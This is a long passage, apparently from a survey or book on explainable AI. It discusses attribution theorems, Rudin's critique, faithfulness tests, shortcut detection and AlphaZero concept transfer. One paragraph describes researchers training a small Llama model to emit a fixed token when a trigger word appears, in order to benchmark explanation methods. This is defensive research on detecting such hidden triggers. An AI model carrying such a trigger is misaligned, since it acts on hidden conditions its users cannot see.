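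A model with one feature shows why this happens. If the bank used only income, completeness would fix the single SHAP value as her score minus the average score. If her score were 35 per cent and the average were 60 per cent, income would get −25 points. This value correctly measures how far her score is below average, but it doesn't show whether the score would be higher or lower at £31,000. If the bank changed the model only at incomes far from hers, so that most other people scored close to zero and the average fell to 10 per cent, her SHAP value would become +25 points, even though every score at incomes near hers had stayed the same.

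Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, for every attribution and every pattern of behaviour near the case being explained, there is a model that has both. First, the feature must be able to vary over a continuous range around its value in that case, with some of the baseline cases outside that range. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour near the case with a simple shape, made of straight pieces, elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Linear models do not, and most attribution methods get linear models right.

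Suppose she has to decide from the attribution alone whether her score would rise or fall with income. Her method has two success rates, one for models where the score rises and one for models where it falls, each measured on the model of that kind where the method does worst. The theorem limits the sum of the two rates to 1. She can already reach that limit by tossing a coin, which gives one half for each, or by always answering "rise", which gives 1 and 0.

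The same limit applies to finding out whether the model uses a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which researchers took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of how well patients survived. This doesn't follow in general, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out.

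Bilodeau and colleagues give evidence that attributions also fail outside these worst cases, which matters because a bank's model was presumably not built to defeat SHAP. They prove that for a very simple family of curves, x ↦ axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn at random from a bell curve, the sign of the attribution can disagree with the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test, while plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data but not on images.

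It makes sense that gradients succeed, because they measure sensitivity to small changes, which is nearly what she is asking about. SHAP's failure here is partly the fault of people who use it to answer a question it was not designed for.

Anyone with access to the model can run it on some higher incomes instead of using the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, whereas SHAP can still fail under the same limit. In one of their examples, a user wants to know whether a model responds to ten pixels where an X-ray might have a watermark. About 20,000 runs of the model would detect a real response more than 90 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. However, the number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features.

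*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each feature separately can fail even for extremely simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and it recommends scoring groups of features together.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

These theorems concern explanations that are correct but leave too much open. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) had already argued, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, that an explanation of a complicated model can't be entirely correct. If it matched everything the model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the people who use it can't tell where. Rudin concludes that they should not rely on such explanations for decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment,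 and that developers should use models that people can read from the start.

Whether the first premise is true depends on what counts as an explanation. Rudin means a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the first one's behaviour, and the premise is true of that kind of explanation, which includes LIME's weighted sums and small trees that imitate a large model. But a counterfactual such as "You would have got the loan at £45,000" doesn't try to reproduce the model, so it can be true and still be much simpler than the model. SHAP values can also be correct, as +0.25 and +0.25 were for both model A and model B. Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" therefore doesn't apply to counterfactuals or SHAP values, although the theorems of Günther and colleagues and of Bilodeau and colleagues do.

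She also criticizes explanations that leave out too much. In one of her examples, a saliency map of the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence for a transverse flute. Someone who saw only the first map would think it explained the label "husky".

Rudin's second premise also covers copies that match the original model's outputs but compute them differently. American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of its scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other factors correlated with race, in a nonlinear way. A linear copy could then use race as a substitute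 for the nonlinear effects of those factors. COMPAS is a trade secret, so outsiders could not inspect it to settle the matter. Rudin would rather call such copies "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

Rudin is less convincing when she concludes from an explanation's errors that a user can trust neither the explanation nor the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent. Anyone who can run both can at least check whether they agree on a particular case, though not whether they agree for the same reasons. A poor explanation is also no evidence that the model is bad. A hospital might reasonably trust a model that had done well on thousands of new patients even if nobody could explain it.

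Her conclusion also depends on having a good alternative. Rudin calls it a myth that accurate models have to be unreadable, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, and she reports that a model with three rules, about age and past crimes, predicts arrests equally well. A simpler model also gives clerks fewer entries to get wrong. If they make a mistake in 1 per cent of entries, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed in performance by at most 1 per cent, and understanding the results helped her team correct the data. The readable pneumonia model fits this pattern. The case is weaker for photographs and translation, where many developers see an advantage in neural networks. Rudin thinks that even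 image models can be made partly readable without losing accuracy.

### Explanations as idealisations

The main philosophical reply to Rudin's worry is based on the many falsehoods that are useful in science. Her worry is one version of what Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls the rationalisation objection. He grants that an explanation like LIME's computes a different function from the original model and doesn't match it perfectly, but he denies that this prevents it from giving significant understanding.

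His main example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted one another. No such molecules exist, and the van der Waals equation, which allows for interactions between molecules, is more accurate. But a student who learns the simpler law still understands something about gases. Biologists go further from the truth when they explain why vampire bats share food with bats that failed to feed. One of their models assumes that the bats reproduce asexually and that there are infinitely many of them. These assumptions remove complications that would hide the long-run advantage of sharing.

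Fleisher argues that LIME's errors serve the same purpose. A weighted sum is simple enough to follow. Giving unimportant features a weight of exactly zero shows the reader that they can be ignored, much as the gas law does for the forces between molecules. LIME also focuses on small changes to the input, which an applicant could make most easily. He concludes that there is no objection in principle to such methods, but concedes that good uses may be rare at present, partly because LIME and SHAP can disagree about which features mattered.

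This seems enough to refute the claim that an explanation is worthless because it is wrong somewhere. It is much less clear that LIME's weights for a particular loan application are a good idealisation. Mittelstadt and colleagues earlier made the same comparison with scientific models and drew the opposite conclusion.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes a more ambitious case for using these explanations in science. Like Lipton, Oh points to the gap between how people make decisions and how they explain them, and adds that others accept this gap in experts whose judgements have a good record. Oh proposes a standard of "bounded factivity", meaning truth within openly acknowledged limits. Oh says researchers should use an explanation to form hypotheses, test these against the world, and revise the explanation if the hypotheses fail. Oh also argues that a readable model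 is a simplification of the world, so anyone who accepts one has no reason to reject a simplification of a model.

The last argument omits a difference that matters to the applicant. She can see why a readable model made its decision, even if the model simplifies the world badly and may therefore decide badly. But an explanation that simplifies the model badly misleads her about why the bank refused her.

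Oh's defence also explicitly excludes methods that do no better than random attribution, for which Oh cites Bilodeau and colleagues. Their theorems cover SHAP, so a scientist who wants to defend SHAP this way must first show that it beats guessing on the question at hand.

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfect explanation of a model that predicts perfectly can suggest a hypothesis about the mechanism behind the outcomes but can't support it. Researchers check the model by comparing its predictions with what happened, and the explanation by comparing it with the model. Neither check involves the mechanism, so support for the hypothesis has to come from theory, experiments or other outside evidence. The asthma graph fits this account, because doctors had to supply the likely reason for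 what it showed.

The strongest objection to the comparison with science is that people need to know an idealisation's limits to use it well. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026) points out that not all idealisations work, so scientists have to check whether they can trust the conclusions they draw from each one. Fleisher himself says that the limits of the gas law are well understood. Oh likewise makes the value of an explanation depend on "awareness of departure", or knowing where and how the explanation differs from the model. Neither the refused applicant nor the loan officer who reads her the weights has this awareness.

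Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts the comparison with science, answering Rudin that science has not traditionally demanded strict truth. She then asks whether popular explanation methods are legitimate idealisations or just deceptive. She finds that the leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods suffer from "idealization failure", though she also suggests remedies. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, rejects the comparison, arguing that a scientific explanation has to be true and that present explanations of AI are a different sort of thing.

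Fleisher answers any remaining doubt by arguing that people also know the climate and the evolution of bats only through imperfect models, and judge those models by how well they predict. A bank is in one respect better placed than a climate scientist, because it can run the model it wants to explain as often as it likes. It could change an applicant's income in small steps, compare the model's scores with those that the LIME weights imply, and record where they differ. LIME already gives a warning when it can't find a reasonably faithful weighted sum. The bank could add the range of incomes and debts over which it had tested the weights, and how often they failed to match the model's scores. The applicant can't find this out herself unless the bank lets her query the model.

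## Testing explanations against models whose workings are known

A bank can't measure how often its explanations match its model by asking loan officers whether the explanations make sense. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. Such a survey would confuse the two. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because she will take the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

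### Why approval is no test of faithfulness

If people understood a model well enough to judge whether an explanation of it was faithful, they wouldn't need the explanation, so nobody can write down the correct explanations to check others against. People can mark the words in a film review that ought to matter, but a model that misclassifies the review may have relied on other words, and a faithful explanation of its mistake should then look wrong to them.

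An explanation that helps users make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that explains a model's answer by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would find the punctuation unconvincing and reject those answers, so they would do better at their task even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached any answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats usefulness as a separate quality, to be measured alongside the other two.

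Unlike Rudin, Jacovi and Goldberg hold readable models to the same standard as post-hoc explanations. Many researchers had treated attention weights, which some language networks use to combine information from different words, as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on it. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to ask for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to use, rather than whether it is faithful or not. Any simplification fails on some inputs, so a critic can always find a counterexample.

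In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue, much like Rudin, that a second model built to explain a black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, though they accept that such tools help with debugging. This is a good reason to test explanation methods on models that researchers already understand, where they can check whether the explanations are faithful.

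### Methods that disagree

People who use these methods at work often have no way to tell which one is right. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

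Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. They took the most important features from each explanation and checked whether two methods named the same ones, in the same order and with the same sign. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, they compared the top 11 words, and for most pairs of methods fewer than one word in ten held the same place in both lists. The methods agreed more on photographs when they scored whole patches of the image. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works from samples, had a rank correlation of 0.90 on these patches. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for several noisy copies of an image, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

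In one study, data scientists and researchers were shown conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, they either followed an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Explanations can conflict without any of the methods having failed. A gradient and a SHAP value, for example, measure different things about the applicant's income. Explanations can also differ by chance. LIME draws its altered copies at random, and in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) its scores for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's did. That experiment could not separate the effect of noise from the effect of the two methods' different definitions.

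Agreement between methods also proves little. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad agreed closely on the tabular data, as one would expect, since SmoothGrad is an average of gradients.

### Networks built by hand

In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early test with a known answer. They trained small decision trees and logistic regressions to classify reviews of books and DVDs, and limited each model to at most ten words per review so that they could identify the words it used. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words on average. The test was a success, but the models were simple enough to understand without LIME.

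In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built neural networks by hand, each with one kind of behaviour. Nearly every explanation method was accurate on a network that computed a weighted sum. In another network, one feature could cancel another, as when a normal temperature stops indicating low risk because the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. Gradient methods gave both features a score of zero, because the cancellation set the gradients inside the network to zero. Shapley value sampling was the most accurate method, with an error of 0.055, while KernelSHAP had an error of 0.470. Both estimate Shapley values, so the gap presumably comes from how they estimate them.

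For text, they trained a small Llama language model to reply with one fixed token whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. A perfect explanation would attribute the reply entirely to that word and score 1. On the version of the model that responded more reliably, deleting each word in turn scored 1.00, Shapley value sampling 0.67, LIME 0.37, KernelSHAP 0.14 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. On the less reliable version, no method scored above 0.08.

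The tests also exposed a bug in a popular software library, which applied one step of the DeepLIFT method at the wrong point. Fixing it reduced the error on one handmade network from 62.9 to zero. Someone explaining a model whose workings were unknown would have had no reason to suspect the software. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that success on handmade networks may not carry over to trained ones.

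There is also some confusion about what the known answer should be. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the correct label in the data from the features that influence the model. These differ when the data contain suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the answer by themselves but help a model to subtract noise. For example, the background of a photograph can be a suppressor if it records the lighting. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) criticizes popular attribution methods for giving importance to suppressors even in linear models. But a model that corrects for the lighting does use the background, so a heat map that highlights the background is faithful to the model. It just doesn't show that the background itself predicts the answer.

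### Destroying what a network has learned

Researchers can test an explanation method on a network they don't understand if they can erase what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output, and checked whether the saliency maps changed. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. If a saliency map for a medical scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

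Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which finds the regions that matter to a late layer of the network, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without any training. People had presumably found these maps convincing because they traced the object neatly.

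When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network block by block, the outline of a bird remained visible in the Integrated Gradients map after several blocks, but the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original almost as soon as randomisation began. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the input image remains visible in the map whatever the network does. A person judging by eye could therefore mistake a randomised network's map for a good explanation.

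Later work has made the test look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put several objects in each image and trained networks to report only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed, so its earlier failure depended partly on the task. The result can also depend on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a network's built-in map looked like a clear failure on one measure and a pass on another. After randomisation, its similarity to the original map was 0.963 out of 1 on the first measure, but the overlap between the most important tenth of patches in each map was 0.109, about what chance would give.

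New methods can still do badly on the test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces one whose ranking of pixels stayed almost unchanged after its developers randomised the last three layers of an image network, though they also cite published criticism of such tests. *GeoXplain* (2026) did better. Its explanations of Aurora, a weather forecasting model, collapsed when the randomisation reached the model's input layers. Its developers call passing necessary but say it does not establish scientific validity. Even a program that turned a network's weights directly into a meaningless pattern would pass, because the pattern would change with the weights.

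### Huskies, wolves and snow

A more practical test is to train a model to rely on a shortcut and see whether explanations reveal it. A shortcut is a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. In the best-known case, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies, choosing the photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

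Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions. The classifier was right on eight images and wrong on two, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, and then answered again after seeing LIME explanations of the same ten predictions.

Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and afterwards 3 did. The number who named snow or the background as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25. The students also became much more certain that snow was the decisive factor. This is a strong result for a shortcut that people can recognise.

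The experiment was small and had no comparison group, so some students might have noticed the snow just by looking at the images a second time. Nearly half had already thought of it. The students also knew about shortcuts from their courses, and snow is easy to see and name.

In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited online workers with no such training and showed them explanations from two versions of the newsgroup classifier that separated Christianity from atheism. The original version relied on words like "Posting", and the other was trained on a cleaned dataset. The original scored higher on the standard test, 94.0 per cent against 88.6, but lower on new web pages, 57.3 per cent against 69.0, so anyone choosing by test score would have picked the wrong one. The workers were good at picking the version that would do better in the real world, and they did best with LIME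 and a varied choice of examples.

### Shortcuts nobody is looking for

An engineer checking a hospital's model usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for, or whether there is one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a model relied on the addition, they inserted it into other images and checked that the model's answer switched to that class more than 85 per cent of the time. With sound models, the answer switched less than 10 per cent of the time.

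Saliency maps highlighted the tag or the stripes when the test image contained them, but no method worked reliably for the blur. The maps also raised false alarms, highlighting the tag even for a sound model that ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a scale of visual similarity where 1 is identical. For the dog photographs, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the sound model, so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which model she had. On the hand X-rays, the model that relied on the tag scored only slightly higher, 0.65 against 0.56.

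If she doesn't know about the tag, she may only look at images without it. The two models' maps differed on those images, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods on the hand X-rays. But two networks trained separately might differ that much anyway, and she has no sound model to compare hers with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all and proposes a common score for different kinds of explanation on this task.

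Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants heard beforehand about possible shortcuts. All participants saw either predictions alone or predictions with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images, or the results of TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a concept that the user defines with example images.

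| Median rating | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

They conclude that no explanation was effective for people without a warning, since a median rating of 3 is not a rejection, and that only TCAV worked for people with one. This seems slightly too harsh. Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3, and SmoothGrad and TCAV did so without lowering the rating of the sound model. Still, a hospital would want its engineer to reject a model that relies on tags, and a one-point drop would not ensure that.

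TCAV can test only for concepts that somebody has thought of, and concept scores can also be misleading. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut in varying shares of a classifier's training images, from none to all. As the classifier came to depend on the shortcut, its scores for real concepts should have fallen. One method copies the classifier with a readable model made of concepts. On photographs of faces, its scores tended to move the opposite way, with a correlation of −0.84. On a second dataset, the correlation was weaker and could have been due to chance.

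In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers added a patch to training photographs of sheep, and the network learned to rely on it. The network then labelled many sheep without a patch as cows. No saliency map could have explained these errors, because the cause was the missing patch and a saliency map can only highlight what is in the image. The researchers had to trace the errors back to the training images to find the patch.

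### Putting many explanations together

The strongest evidence that explanations can reveal an unsuspected shortcut comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. The paper examines two image classifiers that recognised horses very well in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output score backwards through its layers, dividing it at each step among the units that contributed, until every pixel has a share.

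The heat map highlighted the horse and rider for one classifier, a neural network, but for the other, an older type of model, it highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the explanation by cutting out the tag, which greatly weakened the older model's "horse" score and left the network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

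Someone had to look at the right heat map to find this. To avoid relying on luck, a method called SpRAy computes heat maps for a whole set of images and groups similar ones together, so that a person can inspect a few groups. The horse images fell into four groups. The heat maps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the remaining two they highlighted the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

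SpRAy also revealed that the neural network, which had looked like the better model, was using image padding in one group of aeroplane images. Software had added this padding at the borders to make the pictures square, and for aeroplanes it was usually plain blue, like the sky. The researchers had already looked through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the network's use of the padding. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

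Unlike a single explanation, a collection shows how often a model relies on the tag, includes images with the tag even if the inspector didn't know to choose them, and supplies the comparison that Adebayo's engineer was missing. Any one heat map may look fine because that image doesn't contain the shortcut, as Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*. A collection still can't rule out odd behaviour elsewhere, as the proofs of Günther and colleagues imply, and a person has to work out what the images in a group have in common. Reliance on the tag and the padding was confirmed only when someone altered the images and ran the model again.

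Delzer and Bender also tested SpRAy with little data and very few images that broke the link between the shortcut and the label. It performed poorly when the features were complex or the imbalance was severe. But methods that use explanations to correct a model generally did better than methods that don't, and the most consistent one adds counterfactual images to the training data. This advantage would be hard to explain if the explanations contained no information about the shortcuts.

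Other recent methods try to rely less on human inspection. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages saliency within meaningful regions of each image, such as a person or a patch of grass. This method detected shortcuts that occurred in only a small fraction of images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) adds statistical tests over whole datasets, which clustering does not provide. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five false clues in recordings, and the classifiers learned four of them. The paper's program, which looks for sounds that recur across explanations, clearly described three of the four. It described the fourth, which was wind, as a continuous sound. It reported no shortcuts in classifiers that had learned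 none.

### Counterfactuals that rest on an artefact

Counterfactuals are almost automatically faithful, since anyone who can run the model can check them. But in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) found that they can rely on outputs the training data don't support. A model has to give some output for every input, and when an input is unlike anything in the training data, the output can be an accident of how the training algorithm drew the boundary. A search for the smallest change that would get a loan approved can end at such an input. The applicant might learn that the bank would have approved her with an income of £38,000 and exactly three credit cards, even though no borrower like that had ever repaid a loan.

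Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual "justified" if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example without the model's decision changing along the way. The term does not refer to whether a decision is fair or acceptable. To look for unjustified counterfactuals, they took a case and searched the region around it, out to the nearest correctly classified training example of another class. They filled this region with random points and tried to link each point that the model assigned to that other class to a training example through a chain of small steps. If a group of points had no link inside the region, they widened the search.

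In five experiments on four datasets, between 29 and 81 per cent of the cases had at least one unjustified pocket nearby. The highest figure was for a model that predicted reoffending. Some simple models, such as logistic regression, can't have such pockets.

A program won't necessarily pick a counterfactual from a nearby pocket. Laugel and colleagues ran three search programs on the riskiest cases, where more than a quarter of the possible counterfactuals were unjustified. Between 63 and 100 per cent of the counterfactuals that the programs returned were justified. The worst results came from a small dataset about iris flowers. On the housing and reoffending data, at least 84 per cent were justified. The danger is therefore real but, at least on these data, much smaller than the number of pockets suggests. However, neither the search programs nor an applicant could tell which counterfactuals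 were justified.

An unjustified counterfactual is still true of the bank's decision function, so an applicant who met its terms exactly would get her loan from that model. But the counterfactual would give her no reason to think that people with three credit cards repay their loans, and the pocket might disappear when the bank next retrained the model. A counterfactual connected to real training data can also mislead. For example, one in which a pneumonia patient would have counted as low-risk if she had asthma could well connect to real patients in the hospital's records, since asthmatic patients in those records did die less often.

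## Getting knowledge out of a model

To find out whether people have learned from a model, researchers have to take the model away and test whether those people do better on new cases than they did before. Chess suits this kind of experiment because programs have outplayed the best humans since the 1990s, so players should be able to learn from them, and because a player's answer to a new position is easy to score.

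### AlphaZero and the grandmasters

AlphaZero is a chess program from Google DeepMind that learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* still found many human chess concepts in the network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that the program had and people lacked, and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

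They searched the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Each chess position produces 16,384 activations in the layer they used most. They treated a concept as a direction, meaning a list of 16,384 weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept.

TCAV also relies on concept directions, but it needs a person to supply examples of each concept. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own choices instead. From any position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. If a concept motivates the preferred plan, the concept should be at least as strong at every step of that plan as at the same step of a rejected one. The researchers therefore looked for the weights v that solve

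$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a rejected line. The quantity to minimise is the total size of the weights. Keeping it small pushes most weights to zero, so that the concept depends on few activations. (Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the conditions as written, so in practice the program has to exclude that answer.) For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way. The researchers left out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them could be arbitrary.

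Weights found this way may be meaningless. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) checked this using concepts that already had names. For concepts from a set of strategy puzzles, the conditions held 92 per cent of the time on positions the program had not used to find the weights. When they also pushed the network's activations in the direction of a concept, the network solved more puzzles on that theme. The directions for these familiar concepts therefore had some influence on AlphaZero's moves.

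### Choosing what to teach

Many of the new directions were useless for teaching, because they applied to a single position or repeated something players already knew. To find advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on the Elo chess rating scale, a large gap at that level.

They then tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero. To ensure that this student did not already know the concept, they required it to choose the finished program's move in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions that illustrated the concept. This requirement eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They trained the student on some of the remaining positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. That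 student improved much less, so the benefit did not come merely from training on a stronger player's games.

To judge whether a concept was new to humans, the researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. The activations for AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games, although the positions were no more varied. The researchers kept a concept only if they could always rebuild its weights more accurately from the AlphaZero directions than from the human ones. This removed another 27.1 per cent.

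The novelty test shows only that a pattern is less prominent in human games as AlphaZero's network represents them. A grandmaster may still have had the idea before. Schut and colleagues accept that the parts of a concept are often familiar and that the novelty may lie in combining them. The grandmasters' comments, which include "something new" and "not natural", give some independent support for the concepts' novelty.

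### What the players learned

The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first looked for the best move in positions that illustrated three or four concepts, with four positions per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations from the same positions, and finally solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them.

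In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, as most players might. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, inviting a black pawn to attack it from h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, so the extra move isn't wasted. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had stayed where it was. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of the first four positions for the concept and in two of the four new ones.

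An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper does not say which player got which score.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper prints a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, which is what 7 out of 16 would give.)

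Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which seems too small. The usual formula gives at least 0.3 for that mix of gains, ties and losses, which would put the average at most about three standard errors above zero, instead of seven.

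The bigger problem is that the main text describes no human control group. The AI students were compared with a copy that trained on random AlphaZero positions. Without a similar comparison for people, the study can't rule out that the grandmasters simply learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think top players are less prone to it because they constantly look for unusual ideas. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. The study makes it plausible that experts can learn from a network's internal concepts, but it can't show how much of the gain came from those particular concepts.

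Matching AlphaZero's move tests both whether a player can predict the program and whether they can play well, because its moves are usually better than a human's. The study did not examine whether a player can tell when to ignore the lesson, which is the remaining test of conveyed knowledge. This could matter in a real game, because AlphaZero chooses moves as if its opponent were perfect and gives no preference to faster wins, while a tired human with ten minutes left may do better with a simpler move. One of the failures also shows how hard it can be to recognise a concept in a new setting. A player who was behind in material correctly advanced a pawn to gain space, but later rejected a similar advance that AlphaZero chose, apparently because it let the opponent keep the extra material.

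The players got carefully chosen examples, much as chess students always have, and nobody had to put a concept into words. When Schut and colleagues try to describe the concept behind the bishop move, they mention better-placed pieces and the opponent's weaknesses, and warn that their description may not capture the concept's depth.

### Telling sex from a photograph of the eye

Doctors haven't spent their lives solving machine-generated puzzles, and they usually want a sign they can name and look for. One candidate sign comes from photographs of the back of the eye, which show the retina, its blood vessels, the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye), and the fovea (the small area responsible for sharp central vision).

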